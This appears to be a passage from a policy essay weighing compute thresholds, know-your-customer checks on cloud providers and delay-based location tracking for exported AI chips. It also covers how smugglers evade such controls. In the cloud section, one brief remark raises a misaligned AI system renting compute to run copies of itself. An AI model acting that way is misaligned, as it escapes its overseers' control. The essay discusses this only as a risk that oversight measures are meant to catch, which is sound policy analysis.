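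They also think nonproliferation is brittle, because it works only as long as a small group keeps its models secure and nobody finds a much cheaper way to train one. When it failed, a society that relied on licences could have few other defences. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They expect that a government trying to preserve this gap would need more and more control over what people may publish.

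Defenders of thresholds can reply that they leave small developers alone. Heim and Koessler count this as an advantage of measuring compute, since the size of a run tracks the money behind it. New York also exempts universities doing academic research. This reply addresses the worry about paperwork well, but it is weaker on concentration, because a company that wants to catch up with the leaders will probably have to train a large model and so lose its exemption. Under a licensing system, that is when an incumbent would most want the government to refuse it a license.

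Narayanan and Kapoor support reporting, including transparency rules and incident reports, which they think would help whether or not AI turns out to be catastrophically dangerous. They also accept that nonproliferation would be appealing, and possibly necessary, if superintelligent AI were the main threat. They regard that threat as speculative, so much of their disagreement with supporters of licensing is about which risk policy should target. The point about brittleness is harder to dismiss, because a stolen model is a problem whichever side is right about that risk.

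### Is compute a good sign of danger?

A threshold is useful only if the runs above it are more dangerous than those below. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called existing thresholds "shortsighted" and likely to fail. Her evidence included Aya 23, which easily outperformed BLOOM with 8 billion weights to BLOOM's 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the average of the best daily scores by small models rose from 39% to 77% in two years.

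Those comparisons are weaker than they look, because a model's number of weights does not determine how many FLOP its training takes. A developer can use a great deal of compute on a small model by training it on more data. But Hooker is right that FLOP does not measure how safe a developer has made a model, and that the rules can be easy to manipulate. For example, Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological data, which a developer could have avoided by keeping such data below half of the total.

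Heim and Koessler admit that compute is a crude guide to risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors, fewer errors tend to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more danger, but each of these relationships is imprecise. They defend compute as an initial filter, after which more careful tests should determine which safety measures to require. Compute is easy to measure, known before training, and hard to cheat on, since a developer who cuts compute without better methods usually gets a worse model. EU law already uses a similar threshold for social media, giving platforms with 45 million monthly users extra duties.

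Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that changes each year to cover a set percentile of new models, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. An index could be more accurate. But with a moving percentile, a developer planning a run in January couldn't know where the threshold would fall, because it would depend on the models others released by December.

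The case for relying on training compute alone has weakened since that exchange, because many models now gain ability from computation when they are used, by reasoning at length or producing many answers and choosing the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, illustrates this with a model that would once have needed 10²⁶ training FLOP but reaches the same ability with 10²⁴, and so would fall outside all three laws. Even by the 2024 estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, improvements made after the main training run could have the same effect as 5 to 20 times as much training compute. A model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP could then perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10²⁶.

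Ansari still finds thresholds useful for an early check. New York's quarterly summaries and incident reports also cover models in use after training, but only those that crossed the threshold. Legislators could cover some of the remaining models by lowering the threshold, but this would bring in more small developers and increase the risk of entrenchment.

New York's revenue test eases this tradeoff, but a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train an enormous model without having to publish a safety plan or report on its internal use. The start-up's remaining duties would have little force, since the law fines only large developers for breaking them. A test based on compute spending would cover that start-up and still exempt small ones.

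### The balance for reporting and for licensing

A report reduces the danger only if it reveals a problem, an official understands it, and somebody has the power to act. New York's regulator can seek more information and pass reports to other agencies, but the Act gives it no power to stop a run. So the benefit of a reporting duty alone is probably modest. It would be larger in an emergency, when a government that already knew who was training the biggest models could act much faster than one that first had to find out.

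The risks are modest as well. The reports concern a few companies and contain little about private individuals, though they would be useful to spies. Reporting requirements are also easy to undo, and Executive Order 14110 lasted only fifteen months. This makes abuse easier to correct, but it also makes the protection easier to lose. The state laws are vulnerable too, because in December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI rules that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

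Licensing could prevent more harm than reporting, since an official could stop a reckless run before it began. But before the run there is no model to test. The official would have to judge by the amount of compute, which is a crude guide to risk, and by the developer's plans, which an established company can present better than a newcomer. If the licensing requirement kept companies from starting, repealing it later would not undo that, and licensed companies would have a reason to oppose repeal.

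A reporting duty with a high threshold therefore looks worthwhile even if the chance of catastrophe is fairly low. Licensing looks worthwhile only if that chance is much higher and there is some reason to trust that the officials who grant licences will stay independent of the firms that already have them.

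## Identity checks on cloud customers

Reporting laws rely on developers' own figures for the size of a training run. But many developers rent their chips, and the company that owns the chips records every hour of use for billing. Identity checks on cloud customers would use those records. The checks are modelled on the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that banks have followed for decades.

### How the checks would work

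Egan and Heim (2023) designed a five-part know-your-customer scheme for the United States in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

1. A threshold decides which customers the provider must check. The provider converts the chip hours on a customer's bill into FLOP, and the checks apply above a set total, at first roughly the amount that trained models like GPT-4. Warnings at 50% and 80% of the total give the provider time to act. A customer who reaches the threshold without completing the checks loses access.
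2. The provider verifies the customer and its real owners. The company supplies proof of incorporation and a list of directors. It also names its "beneficial owners", the people who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25% of it, with their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers.
3. The provider keeps records of whom it served, whom it refused and what each customer said the compute was for. It also watches for changes, such as a customer who claimed to be running a finished model but seems to be training a new one.
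4. It reports high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs might include a place on a sanctions list, unexplained funding, directors affiliated with research institutions in a "country of concern", or a request for far more compute than leading models need.
5. It refuses service when the rules require it. The government could order a provider to pause or end a customer's access.

Egan and Heim prefer identity checks to a ban on Chinese use of American cloud services. Unlike an exporter, which cannot recall a chip after selling it, a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time and set different limits for different customers.

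The scheme could also make it harder for a misaligned AI system to rent computers for copies of itself, because the system would have to pass as a legitimate company. Egan and Heim raise this only in a footnote, and such a system would probably stay below their threshold, because its copies need relatively few chips. Catching it reliably would require checks on much smaller customers.

A bigger gap is that some of the largest developers own their data centres and have no outside provider to check them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose applying the same duties to computing that a company supplies to itself. They admit that such a company has an unusually strong incentive to report falsely, as does a cloud company in a close partnership with a developer, and they suggest outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers.

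### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues give providers four roles: securing the machines, keeping records, verifying what customers claim and enforcing the rules. They compare providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. Providers could verify some kinds of information better than others.

| Information | Do providers already collect it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
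|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, at some cost in speed |
| How hard each chip is working | Some do | Partly, at some cost in speed |
| Code, training data, model settings | No | The provider does not normally look |

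A provider can use the billing records alone to calculate the most compute a customer could have used. With the power and network data, it can also make a good guess at whether a job is training, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with heavy traffic among them and little to the outside internet. But the provider can't tell what the model is learning, or whether the developer has tested it for dangerous abilities, without inspecting the customer's code and data. Cloud contracts generally forbid that, and cryptographic ways of proving such facts without revealing anything else are not ready for general use.

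Guesses about the type of job can also be wrong. Researchers trained classifiers on records of more than 3,000 jobs to tell apart ten kinds of AI model, and the classifiers were 95% accurate, but Heim and colleagues think a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs that the law requires it to report. A classifier that is right 95% of the time for both groups would flag nine or ten of those runs and about 50 innocent jobs, and somebody would have to look more closely at all 60 or so.

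A determined customer can also split a project between several providers. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers similarly broke large deposits into small ones. Providers could share information to catch this, but Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. Shell companies are another way around the checks. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of company owners would help, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from it.

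### The American rules

The United States first pursued identity checks on cloud customers because of concerns about hacking. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify who was opening accounts, and in January 2024, under President Biden, the department proposed a rule. It would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to identify every foreign customer, however small, and report any that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Critics said that checking every foreign customer would do little to stop hackers and would harm privacy and American competitiveness. The department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. Trump then revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports, but left his 2021 order in place.

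Congress has tried to extend export controls to rented chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote use of a chip much as it controls shipment of one. The House passed it in January 2026, but the gap in the controls evidently remained in June, when two congressmen, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced another bill for the same purpose. Their bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026). Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

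The Commerce Department has meanwhile used its existing powers over exports. Two of its rules are in force.

The first took effect on 15 January 2026 and allows case-by-case approval of chips such as Nvidia's H200 for buyers in China. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), the buyer must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list any remote users that are based in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or that have parent companies there.

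The broader rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The department is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the rule.

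The November rule also rescinds most of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a plan by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to license advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan.

These rules target a different risk from the one Egan and Heim cared about most. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the November rule and said it would help protect America's lead in the AI race. Neither rule does much to restrict an American company that rents a hundred thousand chips for a reckless project, though its provider may still ask who owns it. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) quotes a requirement for "robust due diligence"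 on customers, including indirect ownership, and a data centre can't find its Chinese-owned customers by questioning only those that admit to Chinese ownership.

### How the checks could spread

The original scheme would add little to what the American government can already find out. It covers customers that are companies, and the most private details it would collect are their owners' home addresses and identity numbers. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the government used existing surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. The greater danger is that the scheme could gradually be extended to other purposes, in steps that each seem reasonable at the time.

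Any expansion of the checks would probably start with the threshold. Egan and Heim expect that better algorithms may justify lowering it, though they also say that a society better prepared for AI could raise it. Regulators also have a reason to look below the threshold if they want to catch customers who split up their projects. The January 2024 proposal set no minimum size for foreign customers.

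Identity checks lead providers to collect more about each customer. Chip hours measure a project's size but not its danger, so officials will want to know what the model is for and what data went into it. Heim and colleagues suggest that future rules might look at training data, the design of the model and, after release, its use of people's voices or images. Each of these would help a regulator assess risk, but collecting them would also mean keeping records of what customers do with the computers they rent.

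Other agencies would find such records useful. Egan and Heim want the Commerce Department to work closely with the Defense Department, the State Department, the Treasury's financial crime unit and foreign governments. Interest within the US government is already wide. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. An agency that receives the data may have powers the original regulator lacked, and may face less scrutiny over how it uses them.

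In the last stage, providers refuse service to people whom officials dislike. This can happen through the list of warning signs, without a vote in any legislature. "Affiliated with a research institution in a country of concern" could cover a spy, but also a Chinese-born professor who still supervises students in Shanghai. "Unclear funding" could describe a criminal front or an opposition group whose donors have good reason to stay anonymous. A nervous provider may turn such customers away without a government order. Heim and colleagues say that enforcement should include an appeals process, but this would be of little use to a customer who didn't know the reason for the refusal or couldn't wait for a decision.

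This progression is not inevitable. American policy on cloud customers has both tightened and loosened since 2021, and the exemption for company owners removed a large amount of personal data from federal collection. But the later stages need fewer public decisions than the first, and the records from each stage make the next one easier to carry out.

### What happened in banking

American banks have reported large cash transactions since the 1970s, and they now also identify customers, including the owners of corporate customers, and report anything suspicious. The cash threshold has stayed at $10,000 since 1972, when that sum was worth more than $70,000 in today's money, so inflation has extended the rule to much smaller transactions.

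The Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, received 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions in the 2023 fiscal year. Investigators appear to follow up on only a small share of the suspicious activity reports. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, found that the median bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4% of its reports. Banks may not hear about every use of a report, so the true share could be higher.

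Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in the United States in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate is from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products. Even if the true US figure was half that, institutions there spent nearly 90 times FinCEN's 2024 budget of $229 million.

Ronald Pol estimated in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that authorities recover about $3 billion a year out of roughly $3 trillion in criminal money, or 0.1%, and that complying with anti-money-laundering rules costs more than a hundred times as much as they recover. The total amount of criminal money is very uncertain, and Levi, Reuter and Halliday had argued in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018) that the available figures were too poor for a proper evaluation. Confiscated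 money is also a narrow measure of success, because it leaves out crimes that the checks deter and convictions that bank records help to secure. Still, other estimates of the recovered share are also tiny. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime put it at probably about 0.2% in 2011, and Europol later estimated that EU countries confiscated about 1.1% of criminal proceeds.

Anti-money-laundering rules have also harmed innocent bank customers. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border and estimated in 2018 that 80% of them had closed accounts over a three-year period because of money-laundering risk. The customers banks avoided included small businesses that handle a lot of cash. A bank may drop a shopkeeper it doesn't suspect of any crime, because it loses very little by closing the account but risks a large fine if it keeps a criminal as a customer.

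How much of this would carry over to compute depends mainly on the number of customers. Banks have many millions of small customers, so they have to rely on automatic rules to pick out the suspicious ones. Very few customers rent compute on the scale of a leading training run, and their orders usually go through a sales team that already knows who they are. A provider could investigate each one by hand, and a regulator could read every report. It is also much easier to hide criminal money among millions of ordinary payments than to hide ten thousand chips in a data centre, so the dismal record on seizures is weak evidence that compute checks would fail.

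A cloud company would also be reluctant to refuse an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This protects large customers from careless refusals, but it tempts the provider to overlook warning signs. Banks mostly ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when the Bank of Boston paid a $500,000 penalty and reports rose sharply.

### Who falls under the threshold

Both differences disappear if the threshold falls far enough. The table below assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, slightly above the 2024 price of $1.80 used earlier, and that utilisation is again 30%. It shows what a customer would have to rent in a year to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and to reach one a hundred times lower.

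| Threshold | Chip hours | Rental cost | H100s running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 94 million | $187 million | 10,700 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 940,000 | $1.9 million | 107 |

The customers who spend $187 million a year on compute are leading AI developers and perhaps a few very large companies. Some will be training models well below 10²⁶ FLOP, because a developer's experiments can bring its total use to two to four times that of the final run, as Egan and Heim note. If a thorough investigation of a customer costs $50,000, it adds less than 0.03% to the bill.

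At $1.9 million, the threshold would cover a start-up training its first language model, a drug company screening molecules or a university department that shares a cluster. Because it is based on billing, it would also cover customers who do no AI training but run weather simulations or film graphics on the same chips. The same investigation would add 2.6% to a bill of that size. A provider with many such customers would have good reason to replace investigators with automatic rules, and to drop anyone the rules flagged.

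A limit on the number of chips in use at one time can end up covering even smaller rentals. Cutting the November rule's limit a hundredfold would bring it to fewer than eight H100s, less than one standard server. A customer could rent that many for about $16 an hour.

Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far above their threshold or far below it, so lowering it slightly might bring in few new customers. The forecasts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* give this some support, since a tenfold cut from 10²⁶ FLOP only about doubles the number of models covered. But those forecasts count models rather than customers, and they don't cover a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

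With a high threshold, identity checks look like one of the better compute controls. They cost little, give regulators an independent way to check what developers report, and intrude on very few people. Even thedavidsj accepts some checks of this kind. The case is much weaker at a threshold of 10²⁴, where the checks would begin to resemble those in banking and most of the added customers would be training models far smaller than the leading ones. Egan and Heim would have the government review the threshold regularly in consultation with industry, so officials could switch between the two thresholds without a vote in Congress.

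## Location tracking for exported chips

Chipmakers often can't locate the chips they sell abroad, whereas a cloud company can locate its own at any time. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale creates an opportunity to divert it. Smugglers have used these opportunities to evade US limits, in place since 2022, on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

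Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Nearly 300,000 of the total comes from indictments and press reports, mostly from two cases. In the larger one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Regular location checks might have exposed a gap like that much sooner.

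### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. The Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, to verify whether they have gone to a forbidden destination. Inspectors could visit the data centre, a company could attest to where its chips are, or the chips could send signals that reveal roughly where they are. Commerce would decide which of these to require.

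Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the committee's deadlines with the original ones.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms for exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
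| Stronger mechanisms, if the assessment favours them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the committee's version became law in December 2026, exporters might not need basic checks until December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. The scheme would not cover chips already in China.

Rehman, who has no legal background and wants a tougher law, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes how smugglers show inspectors replica servers that don't work while the real chips go elsewhere.

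The Act's best chance of becoming law is the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate version would include the Act, along with two other bills to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. That vote is weak evidence of how much support chip tracking has, because most Democrats opposed the bill over the war in Iran (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason.

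Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill and needed only Scott's approval. As of 4 December, Congress had not yet released the combined text, so neither chamber had voted on it.

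### How the delay limits the distance

The signal-based option relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light.

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. It can't prepare the answer in advance, because it doesn't know the number.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

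The signal had to travel both ways, so the chip can be no further away than:

**Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 1 millisecond puts the chip within 150 km of the server. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the maximum distance to about 100 km. The larger figure is safer for a regulator because a smuggler might replace part of the fibre with a faster radio link.

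If a server in Singapore gets a signed reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 km, because light can't travel farther than that and back in that time. This rules out China, since even Hainan, its southernmost province, is about 1,900 km away. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in China or from one nearby on a congested network. A smuggler can add delay but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so the method is good at confirming that a chip is in a permitted place and much worse at proving that it isn't. Servers in several places can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

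CSET puts the accuracy of delay-based location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fibre, an extra third of a millisecond of delay causes an error of that size. Checks this accurate can tell Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. Satellite positioning, which phones use, is far more precise, but IAPS judges in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that delay would be harder to fake.

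A smuggler could still fake a location by extracting the chip's secret key and installing it in a device near the server. Relaying messages to the real chip wouldn't work, because the messages would still have to make the long trip. If each chip has its own key, the smuggler must repeat the theft for every chip, unless the design itself is flawed. Ansari argues that hardware controls should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than impossible.

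Disconnecting a stolen chip from the internet is easier. The server then can't locate the chip, but its records still show which buyer's chips have stopped responding. If a hundred of a buyer's servers stop responding at the same time, that is a good reason to send an inspector. Feldgoise describes the benefit in similarly modest terms, as more leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers.

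He and two colleagues assessed five approaches: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four of their criteria: being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in every one, delay-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. The result depends on the costs and detection rates they assumed, but only an unusual combination of errors would reverse it. They would still use inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

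### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Act, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the magazine's November report. According to Foster, Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but in technical discussions they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

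Foster's account would be weak evidence on its own, because it is second-hand and helps his own bill. But Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. On 30 November, Nvidia also announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out its processors) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software judges whether chips are at authorised sites partly by signal delay (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

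The word "untested" has more merit. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 processors. Even if each had the computing power of 2.5 H100s, about the figure Epoch AI uses for Nvidia's newer B200, that would be only around 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. The tool also relies on signed reports, which Nvidia says work only on its two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Epoch AI estimates that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were older.

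Commerce might also receive more reports than it could investigate. The committee's version requires a report whenever a mechanism still can't confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not been diverted. If companies checked 2 million chips and one in 200 checks remained inconclusive, Commerce would receive reports on 10,000 chips, most of them probably for ordinary reasons. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls cracking down on smuggling "almost impossible" because the department's export control bureau has so few resources. Officials could cope by looking first for groups of chips that fail together.

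### China's questions to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip that the company designed to comply with American export limits. A backdoor is a hidden way to reach or control a device without the owner's permission. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claims that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no evidence of a backdoor.

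Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and a few days later published a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." The company argued that hackers and hostile states could exploit a built-in way to disable chips. This is a strong objection to remote shutdown, but a location check in which the chip signs a random number and sends it back doesn't let anyone shut the chip down. The Chinese regulator and Nvidia had both discussed tracking and remote control together, for opposite purposes.

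The American government had already given foreign buyers other reasons for suspicion. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that officials had secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments. Buyers' distrust counts against the Act only to the extent that the Act adds to it, and a rule they can read in advance may well alarm them less than a hidden tracker.

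### What the wiretapping cases show

Critics fear that the wrong people will eventually gain any access a government requires, and the history of telephone surveillance includes some good examples.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys. The next year the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption without letting the government decrypt their calls. Each call carried a data field that let officials find the right key, but the only check on that field was a 16-bit number, with 65,536 possible values, so a user could forge the field by trial and error. Few private customers wanted the chip anyway, and the government eventually gave up on it.

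In 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped the mobile phones of about a hundred people in Greece, including the prime minister. They had planted software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges that switched on built-in wiretapping functions the company had not been using.

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese state, broke into several large American telephone companies in a campaign that became public in 2024. The group copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders, so a system for watching suspects gave a foreign power a way to find out whom the authorities were watching.

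These cases show that mandated access can fail badly, but not how often, because break-ins get more attention than wiretapping systems that nobody broke into. Wiretapping systems are also much more like an off-switch than a location check. The Greek intruders could listen to calls because the equipment could copy them. Someone who broke into a location server could learn roughly where chips are, hide a diversion or raise false alarms, but could not read a customer's data or stop a computation. Much of the location data would not be very secret anyway, since Epoch AI already finds large data centres from satellite images. The identity of each chip's owner and a list of the companies under suspicion would be more sensitive.

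The Clipper chip is the closest comparison, because a flaw in it let people defeat the control while appearing to comply. A location check with a similar flaw would burden honest buyers and lead officials to believe that chips in China were somewhere else.

The government might hold more data than supporters suggest. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Act, says companies would keep the location data and notify officials only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But Rehman points out that the committee's version would also let Commerce keep its own record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. A future government could use that record to pressure a foreign company or its customers.

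The purpose of the checks could also widen. In June Huizenga (2026) submitted an amendment to the House defence bill that would have Commerce study ways to verify whether a chip had been "illegally diverted or accessed". A server can establish a chip's location without any information about its user. Checking who has accessed a chip would require customer records or monitoring of its use, both of which are more intrusive than a location check. Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would go further by requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip. The licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect, so the requirement would in effect be an off-switch.

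### Evasion and other sources of chips

A chip can stay in its approved location and still serve a prohibited customer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which might run ordinary cloud services for an American company or train models for an intermediary with ties to China. It also says that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale, but this objection is weaker because the Act doesn't require real-time tracking. Since chips can be rented remotely, location checks depend heavily on the identity checks and the November rule on remote access that the previous section described. If only one kind of check worked, customers could avoid it by switching between smuggling chips and renting them.

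Smugglers can also change their routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace likely pathways into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Location checks are best suited to the Southeast Asian shipments, because those chips have a declared destination and then leave it.

The larger worry is that China will stop needing American chips. Chips from a Chinese supply chain would not respond to location checks from an American server, and the United States would have much less influence over how developers used them. There is good evidence that China wants to stop relying on American chips, but little evidence that location tracking is the cause. Epoch AI notes that after the H20 dispute, China restricted imports of the chip even though Washington had just allowed sales to resume. Tang and Tran (2026) found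 in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that permission to buy the faster H200 didn't appear to change China's push to build its own AI chips either.

*Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so this stockpile held nearly as much compute as smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Since Beijing left so many legal chips in storage, its reasons for seeking self-sufficiency go well beyond the Chip Security Act, though the Act could strengthen them. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip bills into the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

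Buyers in other countries are a better test of lost trust, because the checks would mostly cover their chips. So far they seem willing to accept intrusive terms. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia now makes neoclouds hand over their customer lists before it allocates any chips, and that it can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. But demand exceeds supply, so these buyers have few alternatives. They may be less willing to accept such terms once other companies can offer enough good chips.

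Nvidia's position also creates a risk of entrenchment. A company has a great deal of power over its customers if it knows where its chips are and who uses them, and also decides which cloud companies get more. The Act could add to that power by making some of this data collection compulsory.

### From less smuggling to less misalignment

The Act targets smuggling. Its location checks would not apply to an American developer recklessly training a model on chips in Texas, because those chips were never exported. Any benefit against misalignment would have to be indirect.

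1. Location checks reduce smuggling, by exposing it or making it more expensive.
2. Chinese developers end up with less compute, because they can't replace the missing chips with domestic or rented ones.
3. The shortage delays their most capable models.
4. American developers use some of their longer lead to make their systems safer.

If each step had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening would be one in sixteen. The last step may be the least certain, since the Act doesn't require American developers to do anything with the extra time. The first three could be enough if the dangerous system would otherwise have come from a Chinese project, but only while the shortage lasts.

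The size of the diversion matters too. The largest single order that one Chinese vendor described to reporters was for 2,000 chips. At the 30% utilisation used earlier, 2,000 H100s would need more than five years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips in the Supermicro case are equivalent to about 141,000 H100s and could do it in about four weeks if they were in one data centre. To reduce misalignment risk, regulators should therefore care most about a few very large diversions, which are also the easiest to notice when chips stop responding.

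Location checks might help more as preparation for an international agreement. Rehman wants Commerce's optional record of exported chips to be compulsory because the parties to a treaty would need to know where chips are. A worldwide cap on training would require a much fuller inventory, including chips inside the United States and those made in China. But China may be reluctant to trust a system that the United States first built to keep chips out of Chinese hands.

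Delay-based checks look worthwhile for enforcing export controls because they are fairly cheap and reveal little about what customers do. Their value against misalignment is too small and uncertain to justify much intrusion on its own. The Commerce Department could let a buyer who distrusts the software choose surprise inspections instead, though these would cost more per diverted chip found. The department would find it much harder to reassure that buyer if the software could also turn the chip off.

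## Off-switches and licences built into chips

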